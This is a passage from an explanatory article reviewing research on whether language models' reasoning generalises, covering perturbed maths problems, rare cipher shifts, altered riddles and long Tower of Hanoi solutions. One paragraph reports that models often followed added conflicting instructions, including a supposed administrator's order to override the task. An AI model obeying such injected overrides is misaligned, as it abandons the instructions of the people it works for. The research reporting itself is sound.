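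score = sum of (1 if right, 0 if wrong) × share of text changed ÷ sum of shares of text changed

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain accuracy) | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
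| Padding with inessential material | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

Golsefid also reports a collapse point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on unchanged problems. For o4-mini, that threshold is 78.4%. No model collapsed under rewording or layout changes. Phi-4-mini collapsed at level 2 of misspellings, and GPT-4o mini collapsed at level 1 of irrelevant sentences and level 3 of padding. The two stronger models did not collapse at any level of these five changes.

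Rewording no longer separates strong models from weak ones, at least on school mathematics, and new names and numbers lower recent models' scores by only a point or two. Noise and distracting text still cause errors in some smaller or older models, but not all of them. Phi-4-mini, for example, ignored irrelevant sentences better than GPT-4o mini did. Text that a model must decode character by character separates strong models from weak ones most clearly. The two stronger models here date from 2025, and the newest models in the Robust Reasoning Benchmark date from early 2026. In late 2026, the leading models still made occasional errors on the variants in Humanity's First Exam, though mostly on images.

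The distraction effect almost disappears in o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 65% drop in GSM-Symbolic looks like a weakness of models at the time rather than a permanent limit. However, Golsefid added only sentences that a judge model had rated irrelevant, whereas GSM-Symbolic added clauses designed to look relevant, which are probably harder to ignore.

Conflicting instructions affected all four models, but a lower score does not clearly show a reasoning error. The added text ranges from a mild suggestion to a supposed administrator's order to override the task. A model that follows such an order instead of the original instruction may still be able to solve the original problem.

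Golsefid's last kind of change makes the question unanswerable, so the right response is to say so. The models did this in 92–95% of cases when essential information was missing. When the question rested on an impossible premise, the three proprietary models did so in only 7–8% of cases and otherwise usually calculated a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, did so in 47%. The prompt asked for a numerical answer, which may have encouraged the mistake, but the same models still pointed out missing information. This failure matters more to the argument from consistency than a drop of a point or two on renumbered problems, because the models carried out a familiar calculation without checking whether it made sense.

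## Rare versions of familiar tasks

A model can often solve a reworded problem with a memorised template, because a template for a problem about apples also works for one about library books. A rare version of a task is a better test because it keeps the procedure but changes a detail that is always the same in the common version. A model that applies a template to the rare version gives the answer to the common one instead of the correct answer that a general method would produce.

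Shift ciphers are a simple example. The sender moves every letter forward by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, and the reader moves each letter back by the same number. "Hello" becomes "Khoor" with a shift of 3 and "Qnuux" with a shift of 9.

Shift ciphers differ only in how far they move each letter along the alphabet, but some shifts are far more common in text than others. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and tutorials still use it. Online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) counted the shifts in a large collection of web text and found that 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. A shift of 13 appeared about 60 times as often as a shift of 2.

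### Common and rare versions without a chain

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 English sentences written in a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They tested every shift from 1 to 25, and each prompt named the shift and gave an example sentence with its encoding. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at shift 1 and 76% at shift 3, but only 2% at shift 2. Counting back two places is no harder than counting back three, so difficulty can't explain the gap between shifts 2 and 3. GPT-4 scored below 3% at every shift except 1, 3 and 13. At shift 10, some of its answers were famous quotations with no connection to the message, including the start of "To be or not to be".

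The same pattern appeared in other tasks:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift 13 | 51% | Shift 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Calculate | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

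Reverse order is probably not harder in itself, because in a further test GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%). Web text mentions those two orders about equally often, but it mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order.

Most of these prompts called for only the answer, so the models wrote no reasoning chain. The results show how strongly the 2023 models depended on common examples, but not whether writing out the steps would have helped.

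### Improbable answers

Accuracy also depends on how probable the answer is. At shift 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made of scrambled words. When McCoy and colleagues changed one word of an ordinary sentence to an unlikely one, both models gave the likely word more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 decoded "of their owl" as "of their own".

They explain this with Bayes' rule. The encoded message is the evidence, and the odds before seeing it depend on how common each possible answer is in text. A perfect decoder would ignore those odds, because only one answer could have produced the message. An imperfect decoder is less certain, so the odds affect its answer. Suppose a four-letter message decodes to STAZ, and the letters favour STAZ over STAY by 19 to 1. If STAY is 1,000 times as common in text, the combined odds favour STAY by about 53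 to 1.

### Where the errors arise in a chain

The STAZ and STAY example comes from *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024), which tested how models perform when they write out the steps. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decoded seven-letter strings that ranged from ordinary words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They were prompted to write one letter per line and then the whole word. GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts without a chain of thought and averaged 32% with one.

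Its accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, and recovered towards 25. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute this to noisy reasoning, in which the model counts places without writing them down and each hidden step can go wrong. It can count in either direction, so a shift of 25 takes only one step. If each hidden step fails with probability *e*, then for a seven-letter word at shift *n*:

chance of decoding the word = (1 − *e*)^(7 × the smaller of *n* and 26 − *n*)

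With *e* at 1%, this gives an accuracy of 93% at shifts 1 and 25, 81% at shift 3, 53% at shift 9 and 40% at shift 13. GPT-4's accuracy instead jumped at shift 13, where noise alone would give the lowest score. The researchers take the jump as a sign of memorisation.

The formula also shows that comparing "Khoor" with "Qnuux" doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of length. Comparing shift 13 with shift 12, or 3 with 2, isolates rarity better.

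Their detailed results for GPT-4, with 100 words in each row, show where the probability of the answer has its effect:

| Shift and type of word | Chain right | Answer right | Right chain, wrong answer | Wrong chain, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, probable | 26 | 53 | 7 | 34 |
| 4, improbable | 21 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| 13, probable | 16 | 70 | 1 | 55 |
| 13, improbable | 16 | 26 | 9 | 19 |

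The chains were about equally accurate for probable and improbable words. Nearly all the difference in answer accuracy arose afterwards, when the model put the letters together. At shift 4, it changed 14 of the 21 nonsense strings it had decoded correctly. The same tendency led it to the right answer for many ordinary words despite errors in the chain. Shift 13 did not produce better chains than shift 4, so its advantage must have come from a more direct route to the answer. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had memorised links between encoded and decoded text at that shift.

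GPT-4 was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters. It could therefore do the arithmetic of shifting but had trouble applying it to the alphabet.

Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o on Caesar ciphers with shifts of 3, 6 and 9 in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*. It decoded 100%, 80% and 68% of English texts, but 28%, 40% and 32% of nonsense ones. The decline on English is consistent with both rarity and noise. Scores on nonsense show no such decline, though each score comes from only 25 texts. The gap between English and nonsense is much larger than the differences between shifts. When encoding English, GPT-4o wrote no reasoning chain and scored 64% at shift 3 and zero at the other two, so the chains it wrote when decoding probably helped most with the rare shifts.

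### Reasoning models

Training for reasoning removed much of the effect of rarity. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. O1-preview formed acronyms from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4.

The gap between common and rare versions came back when the tasks were harder. o1 was better at alphabetical order than at reverse order when every word in the list began with "i". It decoded ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a probable sentence, but did better with a shift of 13 when the answer was less probable. Its cipher accuracy still depended heavily on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.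 Because OpenAI hides o1's reasoning chains, outsiders can't tell whether the chains were wrong or whether o1 decoded correctly and then changed the result.

Models did better on rare shifts in a later retest. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *STRATEGY-INDUCT*, tested models on the most probable of Prabhakar and colleagues' words at all 25 shifts. With a simple step-by-step prompt, Llama 3.1 405B scored 44.2% and GPT-4o 79.5%. The reasoning model o3-mini, from early 2025, scored 93.6% at its lowest effort setting and 98.4% at its highest.

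The scores imply 625 words, or 25 for each shift, so o3-mini made 10 errors at the highest setting. Even if all 10 fell on the 22 less common shifts, it decoded at least 98% of the words at those shifts. This is good evidence that its method for decoding probable words does not depend on having seen many examples of a particular shift.

A prompt that told o3-mini to choose a strategy first lowered its score at high reasoning effort to 24.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to badly formatted answers, so it is weak evidence about the model's ability to decode. They did not test improbable words, which o1 had struggled with. No one appears to have published a retest of shift ciphers on the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

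### Arithmetic in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea more widely in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They changed one convention in each of 11 tasks and called the results counterfactual versions. In one, models added numbers in base nine. If the cafeteria problem is in base nine, 23 − 20 is still 3, but 3 + 6 is 10, meaning one nine and no units. A model that keeps to base ten writes an equally orderly chain and ends with 9, a digit that base nine doesn't have. Other versions used a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, or a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped.

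A model might fail because it misunderstood the new convention, so each task had a simpler check. For base nine, the check asked for the next whole number, such as 20 after 18. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, yet it and the three other models tested generally did much worse on the counterfactual versions. In some cases, arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ten. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed its gap with base ten but did not close it in bases 9, 11 and 16.

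Most counterfactual scores were above chance, and models that did well on the ordinary versions tended to do well on the counterfactual ones, so the results do not show pure recitation. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also point out that the versions may differ in difficulty, since base 11 has an extra digit.

One piece of their evidence for memorisation is weaker than it looks. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell more slowly in base ten than in the other bases. They attribute this to memorised sums, but there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for memorised whole sums to be a likely explanation. The same pattern would appear if GPT-4 made fewer mistakes on the individual steps of base-ten addition because those steps are more familiar.

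These models all date from 2023, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the full set of tasks on the leading models of late 2026. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended questions about the consequences of imaginary changes to the world. Those two did best of the six tested, but none came close to a perfect score. Such questions are much less precisely defined than addition in base nine, so the result can't show whether the earlier gap remains.

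### Famous riddles with a changed detail

Altered riddles have an advantage over ciphers and unusual bases because the rare version can be easier than the common one. In one well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both take the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, and proving it takes some ingenuity. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the puzzle is trivial because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, leaving them all maroon.

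Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made trivial versions of 97 famous puzzles.

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |

For 64 of the puzzles, they also moved the trivial version to a new setting, for example by replacing the chameleons with football fans who change teams. All nine models tested did better in the new setting. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 67% to 73% and o1's from 50% to 59%. The models could therefore solve some of these easy problems but had failed them because of the resemblance to a famous puzzle. On this subset, o3 scored 75% on the trivial versions and 73% on the originals, so it no longer did worse on the trivial ones.

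Scores for final answers do not capture all the flaws in a model's reasoning. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered that a single colour was possible, but it argued this by showing that the original proof of impossibility no longer applied, which does not prove that something is possible. In 22 of its 97 solutions, o1 gave a wrong answer with reasoning almost identical to the solution of the original puzzle. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on 149 variants of 25 puzzles. Models that were almost perfect on the originals often repeated the original solution when it no longer applied.

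The newest of these tests, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026), changed 30 riddles so that the literal answer was right. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick to explain. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% to 34.6% and GPT-5.4 from 86.0% to 43.3%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%.

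Fascendini and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asking for the rest. The better a model could complete a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. But memorisation alone doesn't explain the results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini did far better on the altered ones.

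None of the nine models used its extended reasoning mode, and each was prompted for an answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the results show what these models do without a long reasoning chain. A question that ends "How is this possible?" also suggests a trick, even to a careful reader. There appears to be no published test of altered riddles on the leading reasoning models of late 2026.

### Three ways to fail

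Three different failures can produce the same low score on a rare version of a task, and each has different implications for whether orderly reasoning chains are evidence of general ability.

**A coherent chain applies the common version's rule.** *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a variant of the Fibonacci puzzle, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month. The variant states that the pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile and returned to the familiar growing sequence. This failure most weakens the inference from consistent chains to generalisation, because the chain is orderly and agrees with the answer, but its order comes from the memorised solution. Similar chains on the common and rare versions would then be evidence that the model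 is following a template.

**A more probable answer overrides a correct chain.** When GPT-4 correctly decoded a nonsense string letter by letter and then wrote something else, the chain was good evidence of a general procedure, because it worked on an uncommon shift and on a string the model is unlikely to have seen. But the mismatch casts doubt on the premise that the chain produces the answer. Reading the answers straight from the chains would have raised GPT-4's score on improbable words at shift 4 from 8% to 21%, and lowered its score on probable words at shift 13 from 70% to 16%. Accuracy can therefore make the chains look worse or better than they are.

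**The chain breaks down.** Chen and colleagues found that at shift 10, GPT-4o often put the letters "s" and "t" in the wrong places in the alphabet. A model with a general but noisy procedure would make such errors, and more of them as the number of steps grew. A breakdown is therefore weak evidence against a general method, but it does limit how far that method can be relied on. Readers can find a breakdown by checking the steps, but they may only notice that a chain follows the wrong rule if they compare it with the question.

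Identifying the failure requires access to the chain and a reliable way to judge it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the steps in 50 chains from small open models. GPT-4o labelled about half the steps sound and roughly 25–35% faulty, but its labels matched those of human judges only 71% of the time.

### The comparison with people

People are also slower and less accurate when they add in base nine or recite the alphabet backwards, but this doesn't show that they can't reason. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself prove memorisation. In reply to this objection, Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people may do worse under time pressure but can generalise when they have enough time to work and revise, though they did not test this.

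Some reasoning models behave much like the person in that reply. In McCoy and colleagues' tests, o1 used far more tokens on rare ciphers and acronyms than on common ones, while its accuracy was almost the same. More effort also brought o3-mini close to a perfect score on ciphers with probable answers. One would expect a general method to work more slowly on a rare version of a task because it has had less practice with it.

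The objection doesn't explain the results on the altered riddles, where the rare version is easier. In Fascendini and colleagues' study, people scored 80.5% on the altered riddles and 50.5% on the originals, while the models did better on the originals. Lack of practice can make an unfamiliar calculation harder, but it doesn't explain why a model treats a straightforward question as a trick question.

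## Longer versions of the same task

Another way to test whether a model has learned a general method is to give it a longer version of a task, with more steps but the same rule. A model that applies the rule should be able to keep applying it, while a model that has memorised solutions to the short versions has no memorised solution to the longer one.

Researchers often use the Tower of Hanoi to test models on longer versions of the same task. A stack of disks stands on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. The same rule solves the puzzle for any number of disks. On every other move, starting with the first, the player moves the smallest disk, which cycles through the pegs in a fixed direction that depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. On the moves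 in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, and can't recover from a mistake. Then:

chance of solving *n* disks = *p*^(2^*n* − 1)

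| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | practically 0% | 0.03% | 44% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model applies the same rule with the same reliability at every move, this roughly squares its chance of solving the puzzle. A model that solves 80% of puzzles at one size will then solve about 64%, 41%, 17% and 3% at the next four. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, so a collapse doesn't show that the model lacks the rule.

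Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to calculate how long a task a model can complete with a given chance of success *s*:

longest task ≈ ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

For a 50% chance of success, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.99%, less than one percentage point, would barely change the score on an ordinary test, but it makes the longest task a model can complete at that success rate about a hundred times as long.

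Real models can break both assumptions, because they sometimes correct a mistake, and one mistake can make the next more likely. The limit that Liang and colleagues proved for chains of familiar steps also grows with length, but it doesn't require the errors to be independent.

### The collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known test of length is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which used four puzzles with adjustable size. Several of the researchers had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, which tested models on school maths problems with the numbers changed.

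| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg | 2^*n* − 1 moves | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one gap | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their agents, never leaving an actor with another's agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
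| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of *n* blocks | Grows roughly in line with *n* | About 30 blocks |

The researchers compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the equivalent model without reasoning training. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong.

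On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones.

The reasoning models' chains at first grew with the size of the puzzle, then became shorter near the point where accuracy fell to zero, although most were far below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

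Errors accumulating over more moves could explain some of this. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks. If its accuracy per move had stayed the same, it would have solved about 3% of the nine-disk puzzles. At that rate, it would have had more than a 40% chance of failing all 25 attempts.

But a constant rate of slips doesn't explain all the results. In failed attempts at eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 to 50. If a model slipped about once every 45 moves, it would solve only about half of the five-disk puzzles, yet Claude solved nearly all of them. Either moves become less reliable in longer solutions, or the five-disk solution was already familiar from training.

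Familiarity also seems to matter across different puzzles. Claude often made around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong at about the fourth crossing in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, so models have seen few of them. This resembles the effect of rarity on ciphers. It also means that the number of moves alone is a poor measure of how far a puzzle is from the training data.

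In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on sizes 1 to 7 of the same four puzzles and tested them on sizes 8 to 10. Their best network, with 60 million parameters, solved 81% of the larger Blocks World puzzles, and its accuracy declined gradually to 75% at size 10. It solved none of the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles.

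The network failed at Hanoi even with two disks, which take three moves, so the Hanoi result is little evidence about the effect of length. Mannem and colleagues attribute the result partly to errors accumulating over exponentially long solutions. A shortage of training data may also explain it, since sizes 1 to 7 supplied only 42 Hanoi puzzles, compared with 549 for Blocks World.

### Supplying the algorithm

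Shojaee and colleagues also included a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising because carrying out a method should take much less work than finding one.

Sinha and colleagues interpret the result differently. The models followed a correct plan for many moves before going wrong, so they probably already had the plan. If so, their problem was execution (carrying out known steps), and giving them the plan again would not help.

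The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence for either view because the prompt's algorithm was a search that tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. Writing out such a search can take far more steps than writing out the solution.

### Output limits, unsolvable puzzles and tools

The paper drew several replies within weeks. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the models might have run out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 disks. But most models failed before nine disks, and listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that the models stopped before the limit forced them to. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

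Shojaee and colleagues reply in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move usually comes long before the end of the solution. This is a good answer, because a model that only stops early leaves an incomplete list, not one with an illegal move. They also dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Stopping early might still explain some failures, and it fits the shortening chains better than random slips do. The shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude, which suggests that it comes from training more than from a limit common to all reasoning models.

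Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, avoided the problem by choosing puzzle sizes to fit each model's output limit. A model limited to about 32,000 tokens got at most eight disks. They tested 101 models on 44 kinds of task, and accuracy still fell sharply on the harder tasks, so output limits don't explain every such drop.

Another suggestion was that the models failed because they choose tokens partly at random. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature, which controls that randomness, to zero. The model then began to fail completely at eight disks, slightly fewer than before. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but not accumulated errors, because a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick a wrong one.

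Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of 32,767 moves. The models did so with "very high accuracy", though he ran only a few trials. The result supports the view that the models had the rule in some form, but the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, and a model could reproduce the program from memory without being able to follow it.

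Lawsen correctly objected that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. The original study had counted every attempt at these cases as a failure, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed them. Their main result for this puzzle still holds because models already failed with three pairs, a solvable case.

Lawsen goes too far in writing that models got zero for correctly recognising impossible puzzles. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini solvable versions, including one with five pairs and a boat for three. Without tools, the model failed and sometimes concluded that the puzzle was "logically impossible". If a model also calls solvable puzzles impossible, it deserves little credit for correctly calling others impossible.

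Khan and colleagues argue that the real obstacle was the ban on tools. When they let o4-mini write and run Python code, it solved River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it found the mistake by simulating the plan and switched to another. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the same tools but produced an invalid solution and did not detect the error.

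The 20-pair puzzle has a simple solution because the boat holds four. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, so every actor stays with their own agent. Repeating this takes everyone across in 37 crossings. The five-pair puzzle with a boat for three has no such simple pattern. The case study is therefore better evidence that o4-mini can use feedback to correct itself than evidence that tools let it solve harder puzzles.

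Tools do help more generally. In Srivastava and colleagues' tests, removing them reduced overall accuracy by about 17% for GPT-5 and about 44% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to test reasoning, much as a teacher may ask students to integrate by hand although software can do it. A program is the better choice for most practical purposes, but when it makes the moves, the result is weak evidence of whether the model could have carried out the same steps in its chain.

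### One move at a time

In the original tests, the models had to keep track of the disks themselves. Su, Marques and colleagues removed this requirement in an October 2025 experiment, reported in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move at a time in a simulated Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks. The program blocked illegal moves and showed the models the new position after each move.

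The models did worse in the interactive test than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often fell into loops, returning to earlier positions and repeating the same moves. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that the models follow fixed patterns instead of reasoning. The result does weaken the idea that the models failed only because they lost track of the disks. However, Su and colleagues used no reasoning models in this test and did not repeat the trials, so the result has limited bearing on reasoning models.

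The setup also included every earlier move in the prompt, which may have made things worse. Sinha and colleagues found that a model's past errors can cause new ones, using a task that needs no planning. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But without a reasoning chain, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns with no mistakes. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

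To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect when the earlier answers had no errors, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. In the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, accuracy on the last problem in a prompt similarly fell when other problems came before it.

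Qwen3's reasoning models did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right result instead of a likely continuation. The test also removed their reasoning chains from earlier turns, so they may have avoided the effect by working out each turn afresh. Under either explanation, the effect could still appear within one long chain, where the model's earlier mistakes remain in context.

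The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column below shows the accuracy per step that this result implies, assuming independent errors.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

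GPT-5 managed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its implied accuracy per step was less than 0.2 percentage points higher. DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six steps when it answered directly, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. Writing out the steps helps models complete longer tasks. But addition is an easy case because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the one before.

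### A million moves without a mistake

If long chains fail because small errors accumulate and spread, separating the steps and correcting each one should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made no mistakes using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training.

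MAKER makes separate calls to the model for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns one move and the resulting position. Several calls answer the same question, and the system accepts an answer once it has three more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, the wrong votes all agree, and *k* is the required lead:

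chance of accepting the right move = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.999 and no voting, a flawless run of a million moves is almost impossible. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the run to about 0.1%.

MAKER also discards badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens. In the full run, answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones, so a longer chain here indicated confused reasoning rather than more careful reasoning.

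Meyerson and colleagues also measured errors on single moves and found that the rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew. If a model can make a move in a large puzzle about as reliably as in a small one, the failures in the Apple results must come from making many moves in one continuous text, not from the size of the puzzle. The comparison is imperfect because the models and prompts differed.

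The million-move run shows that a model can apply a known rule one move at a time at a length far beyond the collapse, provided something outside the model splits up the task and checks for disagreement. It doesn't show that the model could discover the rule, since the prompt supplied it, or that one long reasoning chain would be reliable, since each call covered at most one move of the solution.

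### Steps that fail every time

Like majority voting on whole chains, MAKER's voting can't correct a mistake that most attempts share. Pushkin and Abbé (March 2026) showed in *LEAD* that such mistakes occur in Checker Jumping. They supplied the optimal strategy and used a separate model call for each move, as MAKER does. Errors in the Tower of Hanoi were rare and fairly evenly spread, but in Checker Jumping they clustered on a few "hard steps". On some of these, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time.

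Suppose a solution has 195 moves and a model is perfect on all but one, which it gets right 40% of the time. Its average accuracy per move is 99.7%, but a single attempt at the solution succeeds only 40% of the time, and voting with a lead of three lowers this to 23% if the wrong votes agree. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over all the moves, the same voting would make success almost certain. Because each call receives only the current position, no later call can detect an earlier error. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

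In most of these errors, the models chose the right move but wrote the new board incorrectly. O4-mini tended to leave out a red checker from a long row of them, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. This type of network is known to have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols. In the Tower of Hanoi every disk has its own number, which probably makes the position easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggested numbering the checkers too, but did not test this.

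The hard steps also mostly differed between models, so the puzzle's difficulty alone doesn't explain them. A model that almost always selects the right move but miscounts a row of checkers can still apply the rule, even though it fails the puzzle on every attempt.

Their method, LEAD, gives the model a little more context. It first samples several independent predictions of the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the previous one. Sequences that contradict the moves already made are discarded, and a vote among the rest decides the next move.

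GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time on its hardest step with 15 checkers of each colour when it started at that step, but always right when it started two moves earlier. A correct start seems to help the model stay correct, just as earlier errors lead to more errors.

With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour (195 moves), while fully isolating the steps failed beyond 11. GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with up to 16 of each colour and 80% with 17 (323 moves), although the researchers had to increase the number of votes at that size because the votes so often agreed on the same wrong move. At 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution with LEAD, 15 times as many as with one isolated call per move.

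### Newer models

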